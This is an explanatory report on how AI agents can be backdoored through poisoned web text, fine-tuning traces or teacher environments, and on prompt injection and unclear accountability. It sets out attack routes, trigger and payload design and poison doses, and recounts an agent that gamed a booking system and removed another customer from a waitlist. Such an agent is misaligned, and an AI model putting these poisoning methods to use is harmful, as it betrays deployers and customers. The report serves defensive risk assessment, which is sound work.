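# Security risks of AI agents from manipulated training data and unclear responsibility for their actions

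## AI agents, poisoned training data and unclear responsibility

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that carry out its outputs as actions. If a customer reports a broken kettle, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent can look up the order and refund the money.

AI agents have two weaknesses that make each other worse. An agent acts on what its model learned in training, so an outsider who tampers with the training data can make it leak files, move money or run commands on someone else's computer. Several firms often share in building and running an agent without settling which of them must explain its actions or pay for the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers both risks and advises organisations to give agents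 only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

A hypothetical retailer uses a customer-service agent that reads orders, grants refunds of up to $200 and can call outside web services, for instance to ask a courier about a parcel. A contractor downloaded a publicly released model for the agent and trained it further on 4,000 recorded customer-service sessions. Letting an agent handle money and home addresses is already hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice, but the set-up is close to one that researchers have attacked. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained shopping-service agents on about 4,000 sessions, mixed in sessions that an attacker had altered, and tested whether the agents would then send customer data to an outside address.

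### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop, which *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. The model is surrounded by software called the harness. At each step, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process: the deployer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the history of the task so far. The model then writes either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the call and its result to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text.

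In the retailer's case a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests the order record. The harness fetches it. The model, with the record now in its context, requests a refund of $45, the harness pays it, and the model writes a polite confirmation. At no point does the model touch the money. It only ever produces text, and the harness does the rest with whatever permissions the retailer gave it. (Usage varies on this point. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "agent" for the harness itself.)

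The harness checks tool calls mostly for form, such as whether the tool exists and whether the arguments are of the right type. A $180 refund to a person who returned nothing passes these checks as easily as a legitimate one. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as an amplification of authority, in which manipulation that would once have produced incorrect text now produces an incorrect action. It also points out that a small mistake early in a long task can grow into a large one by the end, because each result goes back into the context and shapes the next step.

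### Where training data enters

Models acquire their behaviour in stages, and different people can access the training data at each stage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a command-line agent from scratch in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, so their study is a convenient guide to these stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Hu and colleagues trained their model to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) from those before it, using 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Anyone who can get text onto a crawled page can try to get it into such a collection, even if they don't own the page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined public discussion sections on other people's sites as a way to get poisoned text into training data.

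Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task using a much smaller dataset. In the command-line study, this dataset contained general instructions and reasoning problems, examples of terminal use, and safe replies to risky requests. A further round of training used pairs of better and worse answers. Developers typically fine-tune agents on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. They buy traces from vendors, download them from public repositories, or pay people to produce them. They also run a stronger "teacher" agent on live websites and tools, then train a cheaper model on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues describe this practice as a replacement for costly human demonstrations. Outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an adversary could infiltrate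 them.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Hu and colleagues used shell tasks whose results a program could verify. This stage doesn't use example answers, but someone still supplies the tasks, the environment and the scoring. If the scores come from human ratings, those ratings are data that an attacker can corrupt.

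The retailer chose none of the data that shaped its agent, which came from the model provider's web crawl, the contractor's 4,000 traces, and any page that a teacher agent visited while recording those traces. Once training ends, the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay fixed. The loop described above changes only the context, thousands of times a day.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A crude attacker might only want to make the model worse, but a more dangerous aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The action that the backdoor then causes is called the payload. For the retailer's agent, the trigger could be a phrase in a delivery note, and the payload could be a web request that sends the customer's address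 to a stranger.

Syros and colleagues define a backdoor by how the attacker inserts the trigger into an input, what payload replaces the correct output, and what share of the training examples contain both. Training on the mix of poisoned and clean examples teaches the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears, and nominally leaves its other behaviour unchanged.

A trigger can look ordinary. An attacker who uses a rare string of characters has to plant it somewhere the agent will read. Hu and colleagues also tested file paths that contain a particular company's name, which appear on that company's machines in normal use, so the attacker only has to wait after training.

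A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions. Without the trigger, the poisoned model behaves like a clean one. With the trigger, it produces the payload. Each condition has a measure. Write *x* for an ordinary input and *y* for the proper response to it, τ(*x*) for the same input with the trigger inserted, π(*y*) for the payload, and *f* for the poisoned model. Then:

attack success rate = Pr[ *f*(τ(*x*)) = π(*y*) ]

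false-trigger rate = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = π(*y*) ]

The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the agent performs the payload. The false-trigger rate is the share of clean trials in which it does so. An attacker wants a high success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero, because a backdoor that fires at random is easier to detect. If the retailer's agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, a false-trigger rate of 0.06% would mean three stray payloads daily, which someone would eventually notice. Hu and colleagues measured rates of at most 0.06% on prompts from which they had removed the trigger, and 0.0% on a separate set of ordinary command-line requests.

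Researchers count attack successes differently, so one study's success rate cannot be compared directly with another's. Boisvert and colleagues report the percentage of tasks in which the agent sends data to the attacker's address. For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the payload. A backdoor that fires in 2% of single attempts will fire at least once in 32 independent attempts about 48% of the time. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is a fair reason to count this way for an agent that serves the public all day.

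The first condition also explains why a backdoor can go undetected during a careful trial period. If a retailer tests its new agent on 500 ordinary complaints, the backdoor will not activate unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

### Prompt injection and plain mistakes

Suppose the retailer finds that its agent refunded $180 to someone who had returned nothing. Poisoning is one possible explanation, but probably not the first anyone would think of.

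Another is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads while working change its behaviour without any retraining. The courier's tracking page might contain a line, invisible to people, that tells the agent to approve the refund. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to generative models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Anyone who controls a web page or document that the agent reads can therefore instruct it remotely, and the victim is often the agent's own user. Xu and colleagues attribute the fault to the agent's loop, in which the harness combines text from many sources into a single stream and the model cannot reliably tell which sentences carry authority.

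Injection and poisoning need different fixes. The retailer can stop an injected instruction by blocking the courier's page. A backdoor would remain, because it is in the weights of every copy of the model, and it will respond the next time the trigger arrives from any source. Memory poisoning falls between the two. An attacker plants false or hostile content in the notes or documents an agent consults after training. That content persists across conversations, but the retailer can delete it without changing the model.

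An injected instruction and a backdoor trigger can be hard to tell apart in a log, because in both cases some text came in just before the bad action. But an injected instruction may well also work on a model that nobody has tampered with, while a trigger can be a phrase that has no effect on any model except the poisoned one.

Prompt injection can also lead to data poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues injected instructions into the environment where a teacher agent was recording traces. The teacher followed the instructions, and a new model trained on those traces acquired a lasting backdoor, even though the attacker never had access to the dataset.

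Agents can also cause harm through ordinary error, without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not undo. The directorate attributed this to specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated objective in a way that nobody wanted. The retailer could have lost its $180 in the same way, because an agent told to resolve complaints quickly may issue refunds to do so.

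Repeating the conversation may not settle the matter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that agents can act differently on prompts that look identical, so it proves little if the agent does not issue the refund a second time.

### Who answers for the agent

Attribution, accountability and liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Attribution means establishing which agent acted, for whom and what caused it to act. Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain an agent's actions and answer for them. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. One can exist without another. An engineer might link the $180 refund to a dozen bad traces even though no contract obliges anyone to explain how those traces got into the training data. A law could also require the retailer to compensate a customer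 for a data leak before anyone had found its cause.

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a method for tracing harmful outcomes to their causes in multi-agent systems, and treats this kind of evidence as a precondition for accountability. Nobody can fairly assign blame without knowing what happened, but the duty to explain depends less on such evidence. A named owner can have that duty before anyone has an explanation, and the duty leads people to look for one.

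The parties who might owe it form a chain. The model provider, in the example an organisation the retailer has never spoken to, trains or releases the model. The data supplier provides material for further training. In the example, this is whoever recorded the 4,000 traces, perhaps the contractor or a firm the contractor bought them from. The integrator (the contractor) turns the model into a working agent, the deployer (the retailer) puts the agent to work, and the user (the customer) interacts with it. Real chains can be more complicated. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an agent built on open-source code from a worldwide network of developers and conclude that it could be practically impossible to identify one responsible person or organisation.

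Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create situations in which nobody is responsible, even in principle. He starts from the premise that people can justly be held responsible only if they have control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely what to do. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. The owner of a candle is therefore responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

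A machine that learns while in use has no such manual. Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not write the rule that kept the elevator away and could not have predicted it, and the operator had no more control. Good average performance does not settle who is responsible for this particular failure. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

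Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor even the user who prompted the agent can predict what it will do, and the agent cannot be held legally responsible because it has no legal personality. Krook adds the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual clearly caused it.

The argument proves less about a poisoned agent than it seems to. Matthias's elevator keeps learning after installation, whereas the retailer's model stays as the contractor left it. The attacker is also to blame, even if out of reach. And although nobody could predict the particular action, people still controlled the decisions that came before it. The model provider chose what text to train on, and the contractor chose where to get traces. The retailer set the $200 limit and decided which outside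 addresses the agent could reach. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote that covers most of what matters in the retailer's case. He writes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers.

The responsibility gap here is mainly practical. Each party controlled a part, and none agreed in advance to answer for the whole. Some later philosophers take a similar view. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who hold that the gap cannot be closed, with writers who propose a forward-looking responsibility to put things right, or a vicarious responsibility for harm that a person is involved in but did not choose.

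### How the two problems compound

Poisoning hides the cause of an agent's action. Syros and colleagues observe that nobody can inspect a model's weights for a backdoor the way a programmer inspects source code. The harness has logged a valid request from the retailer's agent under the agent's own credentials. In the case of a compromised purchasing agent, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that such records look legitimate and delay detection. To show that training data was at fault, an investigator would want the conversation logs held by the retailer, the traces held by the contractor and the original model's history, which only the model provider can supply.

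Unclear responsibility means that neither the retailer, the contractor nor the model provider has to work out how the losses are connected. The retailer sees a $180 loss, which is cheaper to write off than to investigate. The contractor can correctly reply that the agent passed its acceptance tests, because the tests did not contain the trigger. The model provider has never heard of the retailer. All three behave reasonably, yet forty such refunds come to $7,200. Each refund has its own ticket and is below the limit for human review. An attacker who understands this arrangement can plan the attack around it.

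This is an inference, not a measured effect, but it suggests that failing to investigate can harm others besides the retailer. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a single compromised model or data pipeline could carry a backdoor into thousands of deployments. If nobody asks the contractor about the $180, the same 4,000 traces can go into the next client's agent.

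## Judging the risk from public web text used in training

The retailer inherits whatever was in the web text its model provider trained on. To judge its risk, it needs to know whether outsiders can add poisoned text to it, and whether the poison still works after a developer turns the raw model into an agent. On present evidence, a patient outsider could probably get a few hundred short texts in, but producing a dangerous agent seems to take far more.

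### How outsiders get text into training data

Research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an attacker to do this.

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, for about $60. In a test, researchers swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of cases.

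The other attack is more relevant to language models. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article and make a false edit just beforehand. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot permanently keeps any false version it has already copied.

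Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none, although the attack was possible. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content, and the only real match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves roughly two billion web pages a month. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could reach that much larger part by leaving comments on other people's pages. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data:

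P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a late-2025 crawl. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted nothing on the live web. They replaced the comments on saved pages with short questions and answers, then ran the software that developers use to extract plain text from a page. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

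The filters then removed all but 5.5% of the pages. Rule-based checks for things like length, repetition and odd symbols passed 28.8%, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. These filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%. Having a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would therefore gain more from finding more pages than from improving the wording.

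Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes. An attacker would reach that share only by commenting on every page that has a comment section. The figure is more useful as a measure of the effort each attempt takes.

Advertising failed as a route into the training data, although it had looked like a better one because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. The code that a web server sends out usually contains only an empty slot, and the advertisement arrives when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl saves the code without running the scripts, and the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but about three quarters of them held sealed frames, whose contents the browser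 keeps apart from the page's own text. The little text outside the frames was Google's topic suggestions or stray code.

A provider can also destroy poison without looking for it by having a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training, as some developers do. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while a false claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. They also tested poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests after a trigger. The harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and without the trigger the content is no longer a backdoor. A trigger such as a file path in a sentence about servers might survive more often than a rare string, because it fits the surrounding text.

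### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the percentage matters.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. At that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Into each training set, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary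 prose followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, and the extra clean data did not weaken the attack. If this holds generally, large web crawls help attackers by giving them more places to plant the same small number of documents.

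The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, though. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They did not train these models further into assistants, and they left the study of backdoors in agents to future work. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

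People now cite the figure of 250 documents without these details. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells business readers that this many tampered documents can open a backdoor in a large language model. This is true, but the backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, which a retailer would notice and which would not trigger refunds.

### From a web page to a working agent

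Hu and colleagues tested the more dangerous case, in which the payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same learned command can later do different damage. They poisoned only the pretraining text. All the later training, which turned the models into command-line agents, used clean data.

The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of its pretraining data. Control models trained without poisoned text never produced the command.

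These headline figures require only one success in 32 attempts, which flatters a backdoor that rarely fires, so the single-attempt figures belong beside them.

| Trigger (4-billion-parameter model) | Share of training text | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
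| Rare string, one run | 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare string, one run | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Ordinary file path, one run | 0.00005% | 250 | 0% | 0% |

If the 32 attempts on each prompt were independent, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²). The researchers measured 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on certain prompts. The rare string never worked on roughly nine prompts in ten and worked about one time in six on the rest. An attacker who learned which kinds of request are vulnerable would therefore succeed much more often than 1.8% of the time.

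The low-dose results are weak evidence. The 1.4% result comes from a single training run and is higher than the 0.8% result from twenty times as much poison, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. They never tested their strongest trigger, the file path, with 2,500 documents in the largest model. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that trigger and number of documents showed no effect by the end of training. Using 250 documents, which was enough for the gibberish attack, produced no backdoor in any of the five runs that tried it.

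After the trigger, the wording of the poisoned documents mattered most. Some documents imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, stating that the triggering situation calls for that command. The plain statements worked far better, even though the imitated conversations showed the model exactly what to do. With the file path as trigger, the plain statements succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the imitated conversations on 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

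Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches the agent a habit of response, while a plain statement teaches it something more like a fact. Later training consists largely of clean conversations, which overwrite the habit. They also show the agent how to use its tools, but nothing in them contradicts the fact, so the agent later acts on it. This is a hypothesis, though it fits another of their results, that the trigger worked equally well with file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. Plain statements are also harder to filter out of training data because they lack the recognisable format of fake transcripts.

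Fine-tuning on clean examples made the backdoor more effective. Straight after pretraining, the backdoor's success rate when the file path was present averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three runs. After fine-tuning, it averaged 92.0% because the model had learned the format in which agents issue commands. Two more rounds of clean training barely changed it. A provider that tests the model only before fine-tuning can therefore miss the problem. Ordinary benchmarks won't reveal it either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%.

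The risk probably also depends on the type of agent. Someone who poisons the public web has to choose a payload without knowing which companies will use the model. A shell command works on many machines, but to trigger a $180 refund, the attacker would need the name and format of the retailer's own refund tool, which they are unlikely to know. A company that lets agents run commands on its servers is therefore more exposed to this kind of poisoning than the retailer. Among the retailer's tools, web requests are the main concern, since a stranger could guess their form. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to act, so the deployer can restrict or check its actions before they run.

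### How many comments an attack would need

Combining the studies gives a rough estimate of the work an attack would take. If about one attempt in 770 ends up in the training data, an attacker would have to try about 770 pages for each document the attack needs.

| Poisoned documents | Result in the experiments | Pages to try | Comments actually posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish, but no agent backdoor | about 190,000 | about 6,500 |
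| 2,500 | Agent backdoor on 1.4% of prompts, rare string, one run | about 1.9 million | about 65,000 |
| about 500,000 | Agent backdoor on 92.7% of prompts (file path) or 10.5% (rare string) | about 385 million | about 13 million |

The last column is smaller because only 3.4% of pages have comments, and a program can skip the rest. Spam software could post 6,500 comments in an afternoon. Trying 385 million pages is a much larger task because it means going through almost a fifth of a monthly crawl.

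These numbers could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Several things make the attack harder than the table suggests. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, so their estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. It also leaves out moderators and spam filters. Only about 23% of the pages with comments in their survey of platforms let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to try about 840,000 pages to place 250 documents.

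A comment is also a poor substitute for a poisoned document. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words and appeared below other people's articles, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiment and about 200 in the agent experiment. Nobody knows how many short comments would have the same effect as one such document. However, an attacker can choose sites whose pages usually pass the filters. The developers of open datasets publish their filters, so the attacker can also test comments against them in advance.

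The largest uncertainty is whether an agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues found that the number determines whether a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish succeeds. If the same is true of agents, half a million documents would be enough for a model of any size. But Hu and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, so if the share matters, a provider that trains on 10 trillion would have to take in 50 million poisoned documents. The attacker would then have to try to poison more than 38 billion pages, which is many times more than Common Crawl saves in a month and could not be done through comments alone.

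A deployer can treat the gibberish attack as practical for an individual with spam software. The strong agent backdoor looks impractical for anyone relying on comments. The 1.4% result falls between the two. It would be alarming if confirmed, but it comes from only one model.

### Whether larger models are safer

The models that companies deploy are mostly far larger than the ones in these experiments, and the studies disagree about what size does.

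Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model rated a sentence favouring the attacker's choice as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. At 0.1% poison, models of every size shifted by 19 to 21 percentage points before fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that shift, while the two largest kept 0.9 and 2.6. In the command-line agents, by contrast, attacks triggered by the file path succeeded more often in larger models, rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

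Part of the difference may come from which behaviors the clean training changes. Fine-tuning on chat changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a preference between two aircraft makers affects those same answers. Clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn its response to it. The format of the comments may also matter. They were questions with answers, similar to the imitated conversations that also did badly in the agent experiment.

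Neither trend is firm enough to extrapolate. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the models differed in text per parameter as well as size, with the smallest getting almost seven times as much per parameter as the largest. They also did single runs in which the amount of text matched the size of the model. With 50,000 rare-string documents in each run, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Noise could account for the higher value at 1.7 billion, but these runs show no steady rise.

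The researchers expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from three small models, and commercial training often includes an extra stage on high-quality text that they did not test. The retailer should not pay for a larger model expecting it to be less vulnerable. It also has no grounds for applying the 92.7% figure to the model it already uses.

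### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are already trying to influence AI models through the web. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes enormous amounts of propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

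The effect of those pages on a model is still unknown. To see what a model had memorised, the auditors gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue word for word. The training data of the large open model they used ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. Tests on older material gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost verbatim a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had saved that story at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Many pages from a Chinese network, Glassbridge, were empty in the archive because they loaded their text with scripts, which is also why the advertisements failed.

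DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and propaganda has certainly entered it. But a model that can recite an article does not necessarily treat its claims as true, and reciting text is very different from running a command.

Much of the other evidence concerns web search rather than training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published a page of invented claims about hot-dog-eating reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours, which is far too soon for retraining, so they must have looked the page up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) covers a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose reported success also involved search. It got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI search summary.

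Search also helps explain two seemingly conflicting findings about Russian propaganda. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested topics. It chose topics that mainstream outlets barely cover, so a search returns little else. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), which reports a larger automated audit, found that leading chatbots repeat such claims much less often than earlier work suggested, and that when they do present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. An operator can apparently dominate a topic that few others cover, but has much less effect elsewhere. Neither study isolates the effect of training data.

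Some campaigners want to make AI models worse in general. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that research on small amounts of poisoned data inspired the project. According to Futurism, the project's members work for major American AI companies, a claim that comes from a source who spoke to The Register. It is unclear how many sites have joined or whether any of the text has reached a finished model. Providers' existing filters and paraphrasing would catch some of it.

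None of these campaigns is known to have aimed at a hidden trigger in an agent, but they matter to the retailer because they show that some groups can produce enough text to plant one. Bloomberg obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that the documents describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence both search engines and chatbots. An organisation with its own websites can publish text without relying on other sites' comment sections. The 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl are already 16 times the 2,500 documents in the smallest dose that produced an agent backdoor, although nobody knows how many of them would pass a provider's filters.

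Text on sites the attacker owns is easier to exclude, because a provider that recognises a domain can drop all of it at once. A provider can't do this for comments scattered across thousands of legitimate sites without losing the legitimate content too. Graf and colleagues suggest that providers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the article, and a deployer can ask its provider whether it does either.

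## Judging the risk from fine-tuning data and downloaded models

The contractor that built the retailer's agent started from a downloaded model and trained it on 4,000 recorded customer-service sessions. An attacker could exploit either choice. Poisoning the model or the sessions takes more access than leaving comments on web pages, but far less material. A reliable agent backdoor took about half a million documents in the web-text experiments, but about 100 traces when the poison was in fine-tuning data.

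### Three ways in

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent like the retailer's. A dishonest supplier can add altered sessions to the traces it sells. Someone can publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for developers to download it. Or an attacker can tamper with a website or tool that a teacher agent uses while recording traces, which poisons the contractor's own recordings.

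The experiments ran in two standard test environments. τ-Bench simulates customer service in a shop, where an agent looks up orders, changes addresses and handles returns. A large teacher model attempted 500 training tasks ten times each, and its successful sessions provided about 4,000 training traces. The trained agents were then tested on 115 new tasks in the same shop. In WebArena, agents operate websites through a browser. Its training set contained about 45,000 single steps, each pairing a page with the action to take on it, and its test set had 165 tasks.

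In an altered shopping session, a tool returns a customer record in which a routine-looking notice serves as the trigger. The agent calls another tool that sends the customer's details to an outside address. It then finishes the job and thanks the customer. On WebArena, the trigger was in an invisible part of the page, and the payload sent the user's goal to an outside server.

These attacks work only if the agent has a tool that can send data out, as the retailer's agent does for courier enquiries, and the attacker knows the tool's name and format. A trace supplier knows these details for the refund tool too, because every recorded refund contains a working example. A payload that pays out $180 is therefore much more plausible from a supplier than from a stranger.

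### How many altered traces are enough

The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter shopping agent leaked data when the trigger was present.

| Altered traces | Relative to about 4,000 clean traces | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

The attack almost never works with 80 altered traces but almost always works with 100. 80 traces is not a safe limit in general, because the threshold depends on the model. After training on 200 altered traces, a 3-billion-parameter agent leaked data in only 47% of tasks, while agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in 99.7%, so larger models were no safer in these tests.

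On WebArena, the smallest number of altered steps that had any effect was 225, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. That dataset was about eleven times the size of the shop's, yet the attack needed only three to five times as many bad examples. The two environments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that the contractor could not reliably dilute the poison by buying more clean traces.

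For the retailer, 100 traces out of 4,000 is 2.5%. If ten people each recorded an equal share of the sessions, one of them could supply all 100 altered traces and still record three quarters of their share honestly. A reviewer who read 50 traces at random would miss every altered one about 28% of the time (0.975⁵⁰), even if they could recognise an altered trace on sight.

The agent's performance would not reveal the attack either. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop's tasks. Fine-tuning on clean traces raised this to 41.7%, and fine-tuning on a set with 200 altered traces raised it to 35.4%. The six-point gap could be due to chance, and the contractor would see it only if it had also trained a clean agent for comparison. Otherwise, it would see only that the model's completion rate had improved by more than half.

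A payload that disrupts the task is easier to notice. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site rather than to leak data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An unearned refund is harder to notice, like the leak, because the customer gets a polite answer and the loss appears in the accounts rather than in the satisfaction scores.

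As with web text, triggers that look ordinary worked better than random ones, so an attacker has no reason to choose one that looks strange to a reviewer. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a passage of normal prose triggered the payload in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random identifiers triggered it in 8.4%.

### When a website poisons the recordings

Tampering with a teacher agent's surroundings requires the least access. In the shop, the researchers assumed that the attacker controlled one tool, which appeared to keep compliance records. Its replies contained an instruction to pass on the customer's details. The teacher followed this instruction often enough that 200 of the 4,000 traces were poisoned.

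The web version had to pass more checks. Agents explored websites, a second model inferred the goal of each recording, and a third kept only the recordings that fit their goal. Hidden instructions on some of the pages still produced 1,242 poisoned examples among 54,000. These examples passed because the models checked for sensible behaviour, and an agent that "registers" with a website before using it appears sensible.

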